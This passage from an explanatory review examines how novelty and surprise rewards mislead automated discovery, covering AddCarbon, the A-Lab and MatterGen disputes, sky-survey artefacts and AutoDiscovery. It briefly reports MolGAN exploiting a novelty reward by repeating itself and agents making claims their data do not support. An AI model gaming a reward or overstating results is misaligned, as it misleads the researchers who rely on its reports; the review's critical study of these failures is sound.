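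Curiosity can also make a filter less reliable than it looked in testing. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates, 800 are familiar and 200 are unfamiliar, and half of each group is unstable. The filter passes every stable compound, 5% of the unstable familiar ones and 40% of the unstable unfamiliar ones. That leaves 560 candidates, of which 60 (11%) are unstable. But of the 140 unfamiliar candidates that pass, 40 (29%) are unstable. A search that chose only unfamiliar compounds would therefore pick unstable ones nearly three times as often as a search that chose at random from everything the filter passed.

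If the laboratory records when an unstable compound passes the filter and decomposes, it can use that result to improve both the filter and the model behind the curiosity reward. Deleting failed experiments would have the same effect as discarding the high-energy arrangements of alanine dipeptide, and the software might keep proposing similar compounds. It is harder to correct the filter when it wrongly rejects stable compounds, because the laboratory never makes them. Occasionally testing a rejected compound would reveal some of these errors, if the compound is known to be safe to handle.

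That condition matters because some unstable compounds are dangerous, and a laboratory can't rely on accidents to reveal errors in its hazard filter. Fixed rules that exclude whole classes of compounds are safer than a model's prediction about a compound unlike any in its training data. A laboratory can also require a chemist to approve anything unfamiliar. Both precautions will block some harmless compounds, perhaps including a few worth finding.

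## Can a novelty score be satisfied without a discovery?

A novelty score can be satisfied without a discovery. A program that only adds a carbon atom to known molecules got a perfect novelty score on a standard benchmark. A robotic laboratory's team reported 41 novel compounds, then later explained that "novel" had meant new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily new to science. In a sky survey, two thirds of the objects that software flagged as unusual were artefacts.

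### New to the model, the database or the world

A result is new to a model if it was not in the model's training data. It is new to a database if no entry matches it, and new to the world if nobody has made or observed it before. Software can compare a result with training data or a database. It is much harder to show that nobody has made a compound before, because the only report might be in a fifty-year-old paper that the database doesn't cover.

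In a common string notation for molecules, ethanol is CCO and propanol is CCCO. If a model's training data include ethanol but not propanol, propanol counts as new to the model, although chemists have known it for well over a century.

A novelty score can also be less reliable when a search is optimising it. Suppose a detector wrongly labels 1 in 100 known molecules as new. If it checks 1,000 known molecules picked at random, about 10 will pass. But a search rewarded for each pass could learn what those 10 have in common and produce thousands more like them. The error rate measured on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to how often the detector will be wrong about the search's results.

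### Adding a carbon atom

In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem with a deliberately trivial program called AddCarbon. It takes a molecule from the training data, inserts a carbon atom at a random position in the string that represents it, and returns the result if it is a valid molecule not in the training data.

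The table compares AddCarbon with three programs from *GuacaMol* (2018), a benchmark for software that generates molecules. The scores come from a summary in *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, and 1 is the best possible. The last column measures how closely the chemical properties of the generated molecules match those of the training data.

| Program | Valid | Unique | Novel | Similar properties |
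|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying molecules from the dataset | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.998 |
| Neural network that writes strings | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.991 |
| Tree search that builds molecules | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.522 |
| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982 |

AddCarbon's novelty score is perfect by design, because the program discards any molecule already in the training data. The tree search does poorly in the last column because its molecules, though new, are unlike the training data. AddCarbon does well there because one extra carbon atom barely changes the properties that the benchmark measures.

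*Adversarial Learned Molecular Graph Inference and Generation* (2019) reports that a program that assembled molecules at random scored higher on novelty than two trained models. The paper also criticises earlier studies for calculating novelty only among valid molecules. If 100 of a model's 10,000 outputs are valid and 95 of those are new, its novelty is 95% by that method but 0.95% as a share of all outputs. Counting invalid outputs as novel can also raise the score. *C5T5* (2021) counted an output as novel if it was missing from PubChem, a large public database, even if the output was an invalid name. The paper did report validity separately.

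None of these programs learned to exploit the novelty score, but the model MolGAN did something close to that. *Encoding Robust Representation for Graph Generation* (2018) notes that MolGAN already tended to repeat itself. When its training included a reward for novelty, it achieved a perfect novelty score but repeated itself even more. The same unfamiliar molecule can earn the reward repeatedly because the score compares each molecule with the training data, not with the model's other outputs.

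Renz and colleagues also devised a check, described in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, for searches that optimise a predicted property. Researchers split their data in two, train two models on one part and a third on the other, and let the search optimise the score from one of the first two models. If the other model trained on the same data gives the new molecules low scores, the search has probably exploited quirks of a single model. If only the third model gives low scores, the quirks are more likely to be in the data.

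Some recent papers give less weight to novelty alone. *Insertion Based Sequence Generation with Learnable Order Dynamics* (2026) reports validity, diversity, uniqueness and quality for molecules built around given fragments, but no separate novelty score. *PairIT* (2026) uses a combined criterion for success and assigns each failed molecule to one cause. Such tests would be harder to pass with AddCarbon if they required a real improvement over the starting molecule. But a molecule can pass a computational test even if nobody can make it.

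### Disordered crystals that looked new

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. Its software chooses recipes, and robots mix and heat the ingredients. The laboratory then identifies the product by X-ray diffraction, whose pattern of peaks depends on how the atoms are arranged. The team reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

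The A-Lab did not earn a reward for novelty. The team had chosen the targets in advance from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. They used entries marked "theoretical", meaning the main database of experimental structures did not contain them, and removed compositions that appeared in two other sources.

This kind of comparison works poorly for disordered crystals, in which two or more elements share the same sites at random. The usual calculations need a definite atom at every site, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. Suppose a known crystal has two elements spread randomly over eight sites, with four atoms of each. There are 70 ways to assign them to the sites. Some are equivalent by symmetry, but the distinct ones could appear in a database as different ordered compounds, none of which exactly matches the known crystal.

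In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's diffraction patterns and concluded that it had made no new materials. They looked most closely at 36 samples that the A-Lab's analysis had identified as mostly the target. In 24 of them, they found no evidence for the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known. They judged 18 of the fits to be very poor, and 3 of the compounds had already been reported in their ordered form. In 8 cases, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted. Many samples had more than one of these problems.

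A magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how the argument works. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure and mix in any proportion. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångström wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203. If the width changes steadily with composition, the share of nickel is

(4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

This is close to the 25% nickel in Mg₃NiO₄, so an ordinary random mixture of the two oxides would explain the measurement. The predicted ordered version should produce an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the pattern had none.

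Other cases are harder to settle. Five of the targets contained lead and antimony, with another metal in place of some of the antimony. When that metal is tin, X-rays can barely detect whether the atoms are ordered, because tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons. Chemists had reported disordered versions of these compounds in the 1980s, and Leeman and colleagues preferred them as the simpler explanation. That is a good reason to reject a claim of discovery, but it doesn't prove the ordered compounds were absent.

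### The A-Lab team's reply and correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied within days of the first public criticism. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he defended the syntheses with new evidence that the samples contained the right elements. He also accepted that a person could analyse the diffraction patterns better than the software had, and said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

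In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive, and they removed one further compound because the software's training data had included it by mistake. They also changed the paper's title from "synthesis of novel materials" to "synthesis of inorganic materials". The original paper said that 52 of the 58 targets had no known synthesis reports, but the corrected version says that many targets, or closely related compositions, have earlier reports.

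The two sides therefore no longer disagree much about novelty, but they still disagree about what counts as making a target. The A-Lab team counts a partly disordered version as a success if it has the predicted composition and the same basic structure, since the calculations cannot represent disorder. Leeman and colleagues treat an ordered compound and its disordered version as different materials. The A-Lab team's definition is reasonable for testing whether a robot can follow up a prediction, but it can't support a claim of discovery, because a known disordered compound would also meet it.

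The A-Lab team says that each of its 36 confirmed patterns fits satisfactorily only when the target is included, and independent reviewers assessed the new analysis. Leeman and colleagues examined a different set of 36 samples, which included Mg₃NiO₄ and another compound that the A-Lab made only after people reground and reheated the powder. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends confirming such results with a second kind of measurement and counting attempted, reported and confirmed materials separately.

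### Was MatterGen's compound already known?

MatterGen is a model that generates crystal structures to meet a request instead of choosing them from a list. Microsoft's *MatterGen* describes a laboratory test of TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium that the model generated when asked for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. Collaborators in Shenzhen made a sample and measured 169 gigapascals. Microsoft called the material novel but noted that tantalum and chromium were disordered in the sample.

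In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the sample was a known material. In 1971, chemists had reported an oxide with the same structure and equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and it was in the data the MatterGen team used to check for novelty. The two descriptions place the oxygen atoms differently, but the positions agree to within the measurement error when one structure is turned by 90 degrees.

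Juelsholt blames the missed match partly on this choice of axes. The difference in composition may be a simpler explanation. The predicted compound has two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom and the known one has one, so software that compares only structures with the same proportions would never compare them.

Microsoft's team had tried to prevent this kind of mistake. They wrote and publicly released a program that checks whether two ordered structures could be versions of the same disordered crystal, and they used it in their evaluation. The program should catch entries that differ only because similar atoms have swapped places, but it evidently did not lead the team to reject TaCr₂O₆.

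Juelsholt also disputes what the collaborators made. The original analysis assumed that the atoms in the crystal did not vibrate, which is impossible and can distort the estimated composition. A new fit to the same data gave 57% chromium among the metal atoms, compared with 67% in the prediction and 50% in the known compound. Juelsholt, who had to guess some of the instrument's settings, acknowledges that this figure could also be wrong and suggests measuring the sample again.

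Microsoft has a fair case. Juelsholt concedes that nobody had reported the exact composition MatterGen proposed, and that chemists disagree about whether a new mixture within a known series is a new material. The only other previously reported compounds Juelsholt found among MatterGen's public predictions were some iron oxides that the MatterGen team had already described as probably disordered. But the known oxide has a bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals, so it resists compression better than the supposed discovery.

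A curiosity-driven search that counted every unreported mixture as new would have an almost unlimited supply of rewards. According to Juelsholt, oxides of this type exist from about 35% to 100% chromium. That range contains 66 compositions at steps of 1%, and 651 at steps of 0.1%. The search could work through them one by one, earning a reward for each unreported composition.

### Counting only unreported, ordered compounds

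The success rate in one recent experiment depends heavily on how success is defined. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable. Eight formed an ordered structure with the intended composition. Three of these turned out to be in the literature already, another had a composition that chemists had listed in 1974 without giving its structure, and another was an ordered relative of a known disordered compound. The remaining three, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were new ordered compounds with no earlier report of any kind.

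The team had tried to exclude known compounds before starting, mainly by using the databases' own labels. But the Materials Project still wrongly labeled YSnCu as theoretical, although the compound was in the main database of experimental structures. The team found this report and the other earlier ones only after a more thorough literature search.

The team classed the products of ten more targets as disordered versions of the predicted compounds. For three of these, the measurements could not rule out the ordered version. In two of those three, iron and cobalt atoms scatter X-rays so similarly that the peaks showing their order would be at most 0.04% as strong as the main peak.

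A few checks would have screened out most of the failures beforehand. The team used a neural network to estimate how likely each compound was to be disordered, based only on its composition. None of the 14 targets with an estimated probability above 50% formed as predicted. Another 11 targets had a probability below 20%, were stable according to one of the databases, and had structures that were calculated to survive small vibrations. Eight of those 11 formed an ordered structure, and none of the other 23 targets did. The pattern is impressive, but the team found it in the same 34 results that it explains, so it needs testing on new compounds. The neural network was also trained on known compounds, so, like stability filters, it is less reliable for unfamiliar ones.

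### Artefacts in a sky survey

In *Anomaly detection in the Zwicky Transient Facility DR3*, Malanchev, Pruzhinskaya and colleagues (2020) searched for unusual objects in data from a California telescope that repeatedly photographs the northern sky. They used 42 numbers to describe how the brightness of each of more than 2.25 million objects changed over time, then used four algorithms to look for objects unlike the rest. Bulanadi and colleagues later applied three of these algorithms to microscope data.

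The algorithms picked out 277 objects, which experts then examined. Of these, 188 (68%) were artefacts, 66 (24%) were real objects that astronomers had already reported, and 23 (8%) were real objects missing from the catalogues. The artefacts included faults in the image processing and a known asteroid passing in front of a star. The real objects included four possible supernovae and a flare from a red dwarf star.

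A better outlier detector would not necessarily find fewer artefacts. A bad column of pixels or a satellite track causes brightness changes that few stars show, so the algorithms correctly flagged these objects as unusual. Malanchev and colleagues therefore use "outlier" for anything the software flags and reserve "anomaly" for an object that an expert has confirmed as scientifically interesting. Their experts checked the original images and existing catalogues, and observed a few objects again with other telescopes.

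The experts' labels can also improve later searches. The team found that a simple relation between two of the 42 numbers helps to identify artefacts. If such a filter removed 80% of the artefacts and 10% of the real objects, about 38 artefacts and 80 real objects would remain, and the share of real objects would rise from 32% to 68%. The roughly nine real objects lost might include the strangest ones if their brightness changed in ways that resemble a fault.

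These algorithms worked on stored data, so they could not collect more artefacts. A telescope that used the same scores to choose its next target might collect more, for example by favouring a faulty part of its camera, much as a curiosity-driven laboratory might end up studying a worn pump.

### Complicated events in particle physics

Physicists also look for unusual events with autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary events should reconstruct those well and unfamiliar ones badly, so physicists can use the size of its error as a novelty score.

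*Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (2021) tested this on images of jets, which are narrow sprays of particles from a collision. Most jets come from ordinary quarks and gluons, while a few come from the much heavier top quark. An autoencoder trained on ordinary jets made larger errors when rebuilding top-quark jets, as intended. But when the researchers trained it on top-quark jets instead, so that ordinary jets were the unfamiliar kind, it still rebuilt the ordinary jets better.

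This happens because ordinary jets are simpler. Images with fewer lit pixels are easier to rebuild, and ordinary jets are easier on average even with the same number of lit pixels. Suppose a network's error is 0.01 per lit pixel for a familiar type of jet and 0.02 for an unfamiliar type. A familiar jet with 60 lit pixels scores 0.60, while an unfamiliar one with 20 scores only 0.40. A search that kept the highest scores would select the familiar jet.

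Dividing by the number of lit pixels would solve this invented example but not the real problem, because the difference remained when pixel counts were equal. The paper suggests that the autoencoder's limited ability to rebuild images may cause much of the bias. If so, a better network could help, since these errors come from an inadequate model and not from irreducible noise. The paper also warns against assuming that new physics will look more complicated than ordinary events. Swapping the familiar and unfamiliar data is a useful check, because a detector that responds only to complexity will pass in one direction and fail in the other.

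### Distance from a record

All these scores measure how far a result is from a record of earlier results. A result can be far from the record because it is a discovery, because it is an error, or because the record is incomplete or describes the same thing differently. The distance alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, or whether a real difference matters to anyone.

Better matching also helps less when discoveries are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are new to the world and a database check identifies 95% of the other 990 as known. About 50 known candidates will still pass, so even if all 10 discoveries pass, they will make up only about 17% of the results. If the check identified 99%, about 10 known candidates would pass, and about half of the results would still not be new.

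## Can AI agents that seek surprising results be misled by chance?

AI agents that seek surprising results can in principle be misled by chance, but no one seems to have published a count of how often this happens. The clearest case is AutoDiscovery, which is rewarded when a test changes a language model's estimate of how likely a hypothesis is to be true. Static on a screen would soon stop earning that reward, but a chance result that changes the estimate earns as much as a real discovery. There is better evidence for two related problems: the same finding can register as surprising repeatedly, and agents' conclusions often go beyond what their data support.

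### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches existing datasets for patterns without a research question. One language model proposes an analysis, such as a comparison between two groups of people, and another predicts the outcome. This prediction becomes the hypothesis. Other models write the code, interpret the output and check that the analysis followed the plan.

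To measure surprise, the system asks a language model n times before the test whether the hypothesis is true and counts the "true" answers, k₁. The answers can differ because the software samples them with some randomness. The system then shows the model the test results, asks another n times, and counts the "true" answers again, k₂. The main experiments used GPT-4o, with n = 30.

The software converts these counts into Beta distributions, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and gets narrower as a and b grow. The beliefs before and after the test are

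before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

The second distribution includes the model's answers from both rounds. The Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two distributions.

A hypothesis counts as a surprise only if the mean belief reaches or crosses 0.5. Suppose n is 10 and the model answers "true" 8 times before the test and once after it. The belief goes from Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75, to Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45, so the hypothesis counts as a surprise. If the model had answered "true" 3 times after the test, the mean would have fallen only to 0.55, and the system would have received no reward.

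To choose what to test next, AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. The language model proposes each new hypothesis after reading the results on the branch above it. The search picks branches by the score

(surprises in the branch)/N + C√(2 ln M/N)

Here N is the number of visits to the branch, M is the number of visits to its parent, and C sets the strength of the second term. The first term favours branches that have often produced surprises, and the second favours branches the search has rarely tried.

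### More surprises, and surprised experts

Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods that used the same reward, and did best on 17 of the datasets. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, it did no better than a simpler search that always extended the highest-scoring branch. These comparisons measure how efficiently each search finds surprises, but not how many of them are true.

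The team also asked people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field to rate 1,620 hypotheses from four of the datasets. The raters were surprised by 67% of the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had found surprising. When the system was instead rewarded for hypotheses that the model called surprising when asked directly, the figure was 11%. It was 15% when the reward was for hypotheses the model called interesting, and 21% for those it called useful.

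This is good evidence that the reward finds results people don't expect, but not that those results are correct. The survey asked raters how strongly they believed each hypothesis, so a result seems to have counted as surprising when it disagreed with their belief. Flukes would easily pass this test, because they often contradict what informed people believe. The raters also found AutoDiscovery's hypotheses no more interesting or useful than those from the other three rewards.

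### Which kinds of noise earn the reward

Bayesian surprise handles the original noisy TV well. Suppose an observer has seen 1,000 coin flips, half of them heads. One more head moves the estimated chance of heads from 0.5 to about 0.5005. The observer's beliefs barely change, so the surprise is close to zero, whereas a prediction-error reward would stay high.

Noise can mislead these agents when it looks like evidence. If left-handed people in a small dataset earn more than right-handed people by chance, a test may show a significant difference. A model given this result may start to rate it as likely that left-handedness raises earnings, and AutoDiscovery will reward that change in full.

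An ideal Bayesian reasoner would be harder to fool. Suppose a hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, and the test gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. A positive result should raise the reasoner's belief to only 14%, well below the 50% it must cross to count as a surprise. If the reasoner's beliefs were always accurate, any hypothesis that rose past 50% would be more likely true than false.

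AutoDiscovery's formula does not provide this protection, because it gives the two rounds of answers equal weight no matter how strong the evidence is. If the model answers "true" 0 times out of 30 before the test and 30 times out of 30 after it, the mean belief rises from 0.03 to exactly 0.5, which counts as a surprise. Even the least plausible hypothesis can therefore earn the reward from a single test, as long as the model accepts the result without question.

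There is some evidence that GPT-4o gives too much weight to new information. In a February 2026 update to their paper, Agarwal and colleagues gave it the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, and its initial belief was 0.96. After they showed it 25 statements in favour and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51, as if it had forgotten everything it knew. Combining its answers from before and after gave a more sensible 0.74. However, the evidence in this test was evenly balanced, and combining answers helps less when a fluke points clearly in one direction. Newer models may also be better at discounting weak evidence.

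The update lets researchers reduce the weight of the second round. With half the weight, the belief in the earlier example would fall from 0.75 to 0.56 instead of 0.45, so it would no longer cross the threshold. However, lowering the weight of every test equally would hide real discoveries as well as flukes. Giving a test of 80 people less weight than a test of 80,000 would be better.

### Why surprising results are more often false

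Even a careful test produces more false discoveries when the hypotheses are unlikely to begin with. The table is calculated for 1,000 hypotheses, a test that detects 80% of true effects (its statistical power) and a false-positive rate of 5%. The last column applies if researchers repeat each positive test on a new data set of the same size.

| Hypotheses that are true | True positives | False positives | Positives that are true | True after a second positive test |
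|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% | 97% |
| 1% | 8 | About 50 | 14% | 72% |

A search for surprising positive results leads to the lower rows of this table, because it favours hypotheses to which the model assigns a low probability. If those probabilities are accurate, the most surprising positive results will also be the least reliable. Even if all 500 hypotheses in a run were false, about 25 would still test positive.

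Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises went in the other direction: the model predicted that the data would support a hypothesis, and they didn't. Chance can produce these surprises too. Suppose 900 of 1,000 hypotheses are true. A test with 80% power will miss 180 of them and correctly reject 95 of the 100 false ones, so about 65% of the negative results will be wrong. That share is higher for small datasets because tests on them have less power. One of the paper's example analyses, which looks for predictors of cognitive test scores, has data on only 80 people.

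Unlike a noisy television, a fixed dataset gives the same answer every time the same analysis is repeated. The system can't find new flukes by repeating a test, but it can find them by analysing the data in a new way. Twenty yes-or-no variables, taken two at a time, define 760 subgroups, and each could produce a fluke. AutoDiscovery's instructions encourage the model to analyse subsets of the data and to create new variables from existing ones.

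One fluke can also attract more tests. If a branch has produced 2 surprises in 10 tests, a fluke on the next test raises its average from 0.20 to 0.27, so the search becomes more likely to return to that branch. The model will then propose related hypotheses, for example about left-handed men or left-handed people over 40. Tests of these hypotheses use many of the same rows, so they may well repeat the fluke.

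### What the team checked

Agarwal and colleagues had two people examine 175 of the analyses from one dataset, who judged at least 98% to be valid tests that the code carried out faithfully. This rules out many programming errors, but a correct analysis can still find a chance pattern.

The paper doesn't describe correcting for the total number of hypotheses in a run or using separate data to confirm the surprises. In one example, the code appears to adjust for several comparisons within a single analysis, but that doesn't account for the other 499 analyses. The paper warns that the system can produce spurious findings without human oversight, particularly when the language model invents variables that are not in the dataset.

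The simplest correction for multiple testing divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 500 tests, the threshold would be 0.01%, which would almost eliminate false positives. But a test with 80% power at the 5% threshold would then detect only about 14% of true effects.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) proposes a less drastic correction for systems that might test 2,000 hypotheses overnight. Its method adjusts the significance threshold as results arrive, to keep the expected share of reported findings that are false below a chosen limit. The software also prevents an agent from running a test without updating the statistical record, so the agent can't omit failed attempts. The limit is guaranteed only under certain assumptions about the tests, which a program can violate without anyone noticing.

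### Independent tests of AutoDiscovery

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tested AutoDiscovery on artificial datasets in which the researchers had planted 351 causes of various outcomes. Only 21% of its distinct claims were correct, and it found 38% of the planted causes. A language model that could not run code did almost as well (18% and 33%), and Claude Code, a general coding agent, did better (31% and 39%).

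The paper suggests that the surprise reward may favour unexpected associations over real but unsurprising causes. This is plausible, because the datasets contained decoy variables that were correlated with the outcome but had no effect on it. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, since the agents differed in many other ways.

Chance probably explains few of the errors, because each dataset had between 1 and 10 million rows. With a million rows, comparing two equal halves typically measures a difference in a yes-or-no outcome to within about 0.1 percentage points. The scoring was also strict. A claim usually had to give the size of the effect to within 10%, so some of the 79% of claims scored as wrong may have described real patterns.

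HypAgent, the study's own agent, got 47% of its claims right. That fell to 16% without the stage of its search that looks for conditions that change an effect and for other variables that might explain it. Large datasets reduce the risk of flukes, but an agent still has to rule out misleading correlations.

*StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared several agents on 40 tasks with real data. A second language model scored each claim from 1 to 5 for how well the analysis supported it and for how much it added to a basic first look at the data.

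| Agent | Support | Added value | Claims scoring at least 4 on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain coding agent | 4.22 | 2.47 | 12.3% |
| AutoDiscovery | 3.70 | 2.59 | 9.3% |
| StatefulDiscovery | 3.76 | 3.09 | 24.5% |

AutoDiscovery's claims were on average less well supported than those of a plain coding agent, though its scores varied widely between tasks. Each agent could run code only 40 times, which may have disadvantaged AutoDiscovery because its search is designed for hundreds of tests. The scores also don't measure whether a claim is true, so a fluke that an agent analysed correctly and described accurately could get full marks for support.

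When a result differs from what the agent expected, StatefulDiscovery records it as a concern or a pattern to investigate instead of rewarding the surprise. Each investigation also includes checks for artefacts and for results that depend on a few data points or a particular method. Its average support score was still about the same as AutoDiscovery's, so its advantage came mainly from more valuable claims.

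### Surprised again by the same finding

*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness in AutoDiscovery's reward. The system compares every result with the model's original beliefs, even if earlier tests should already have changed them. If the finding that left-handed people earn more counts as surprising, the same pattern can count again for left-handed men and again for left-handed people over 40. Similarly, the fixed novelty score in the microscope experiments stayed high for an unusual area even after the microscope had measured it.

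The team tried showing the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its initial belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, this reduced the average number of surprises from about 85 to 53 (roughly 37.5%). The team calls the difference spurious, but it is a net figure, because showing the earlier results removed 53.5% of the original surprises and created new ones equal to 16% of the original number.

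Human experts gave somewhat lower estimates. The team showed specialists in neuroscience and social science a set of hypotheses with related earlier findings. Of the hypotheses that had surprised AutoDiscovery, the experts judged 13 of 44 in neuroscience (about 30%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%) to be less than truly surprising given those findings.

Changing only the reward to use updated beliefs led the search to test different hypotheses, but it found almost the same number of surprises by the new measure. One reason may be that the reward influenced only which branch the search extended. Within a branch, the software still picked its next hypothesis at random from a list of suggestions.

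The team therefore changed how the software picks from the list. It now skips a hypothesis if earlier results have shifted the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, removes near-duplicates, and chooses the remaining hypothesis least similar to earlier ones. In runs of 500 hypotheses, these changes increased the number of surprises under updated beliefs by 30.62%, or about 41 per run. Removing duplicates from the original search accounted for roughly half of this gain.

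These changes should stop one fluke from earning the reward many times, but they could also make the fluke harder to correct. Once the model treats a false result as evidence, the software may skip a related test that would have exposed the error, because the model already seems able to predict that test's result. The team acknowledges that its method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when there is stronger or conflicting evidence. The team also measured success by counting surprises, so the 30.62% improvement doesn't show that the new search finds more true results.

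### Are these agents curious?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents explore at random and are not curious. Schmidhuber, who described the noisy-TV problem in 1991, is a co-author. They start from the fact that a language model's weights normally stay fixed during use. Asking for more varied answers, searching through a tree of ideas or adding notes to the prompt changes what the model produces, but not how it turns a prompt into an answer.

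They reserve the word "curious" for agents that meet four conditions:

- The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve because of what it observes during the task.
- It chooses actions that it expects to improve those predictions.
- The improvement lasts after the original observations have left the model's prompt.

A fully open-ended agent must also choose for itself what to investigate. Many systems described as curious don't meet this standard. Some reward a model for producing unusual text, which reveals nothing about the outside world. Others store useful experiences but don't choose actions in order to learn.

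The paper answers three objections. The first is that a language model does learn from its prompt, since its predictions improve as evidence accumulates there. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve its predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the text no longer fits in the prompt. The second objection is that agents already interact with the world when they run code or search the web. The paper responds that an agent can observe a result without using it to improve its predictions. The third is that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. It does, but usually between tasks, too late to affect the next experiment in the current one.

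AutoDiscovery is a partial exception. Its reward depends on real data, and its results affect what it tests next, but those results stay in the search tree and don't change the underlying model. The 2026 follow-up supports part of the criticism, since fixed beliefs caused the repeated surprises. It also suggests that the weights may not need to change, because retrieving earlier results removed many of those surprises.

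Some of this dispute is about what to call the agents, but researchers can test the conditions. For example, they can clear an agent's prompt while keeping its stored notes. If its predictions stay accurate, and then get worse when the researchers delete the notes too, the agent had kept what it learned in those notes. Researchers can also check whether the agent prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and whether this preference disappears when they remove the curiosity reward.

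An agent could pass all these tests and count as curious while repeatedly choosing experiments with random outcomes. This could happen if it used prediction error to decide where it should expect to learn, which Amayuelas and colleagues allow alongside information gain and learning progress.

### Checking beliefs against the evidence

In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents keep better track of what their experiments had shown. They first examined the failures of a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. The agent often made claims that its own data didn't support, considered too few explanations, or kept a belief after recognising evidence against it.

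Their system, EpiCompass, keeps a tree of hypotheses. After each experiment, it labels the result as supporting, conflicting with or irrelevant to each hypothesis, and the language model updates its confidence in all of them. When the agent needs a new hypothesis, it generates four candidates and chooses one by how well it fits the evidence and whether it opens a promising new direction. When the agent first submits an answer, the system shows it the whole tree. The agent can then revise the answer, run more experiments within its budget or submit the same answer again.

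The team tested EpiCompass with three language models on simulated experiments. The table shows how often the simple agent and EpiCompass found the correct law.

| Language model | Altered laws of physics: simple agent | Altered laws of physics: EpiCompass | Enzyme reactions: simple agent | Enzyme reactions: EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 64.2% | 79.0% |
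| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 87.7% | 90.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 69.1% | 85.2% |

A third benchmark gave the agents noisy observations of moving particles in worlds with unfamiliar physics. EpiCompass reduced the error in predicting the particles' paths at least tenfold with every model, but it still passed at most about 15% of these tasks on a single attempt.

Yu and colleagues also counted errors in 243 runs on the altered laws of physics. Unsupported claims appeared in 25.1% of runs with the simple agent and 19.8% with EpiCompass. Failures to revise a belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%, while failures to explore widely enough fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%. Removing the belief updates lowered accuracy on the enzyme reactions from 79.0% to 67.9%, so at least some of the benefit came from reassessing old hypotheses.

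These agents have an advantage over AutoDiscovery because they can run new experiments, and a fluke in one experiment is unlikely to recur in the next. But EpiCompass doesn't require the agent to repeat a surprising result. If a noisy measurement fits a false hypothesis, the system can label it as support, and the final check will use the same label. The error counts have no separate category for chance findings, so they can't show whether the audit makes such findings less common.

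## Which curiosity rewards ignore noise, and what do they cost?

A reward based on expected learning ignores noise if the system has an accurate estimate of how noisy each experiment is. A laboratory usually has to repeat experiments to get that estimate, which is the main drawback. Other rewards don't need an explicit estimate, and several of them have resisted noise in simulated tests. But those tests often ran for thousands of steps, while a laboratory may be able to run only 100 to 1,000 experiments.

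### Two reactions

Suppose a robot can run either of two reactions and measure the yield. Reaction A is reproducible, but nobody has explored it, so the model's estimate of its average yield is uncertain. Reaction B is erratic, but the model already estimates its average yield fairly well.

| | Reaction A | Reaction B |
|---|---|---|
| Model variance (uncertainty about the average yield) | 4 | 1 |
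| Noise variance | 0.04 | 9 |
| Expected squared error of the next prediction | 4.04 | 10 |
| Information gain from the next run | 2.31 | 0.053 |

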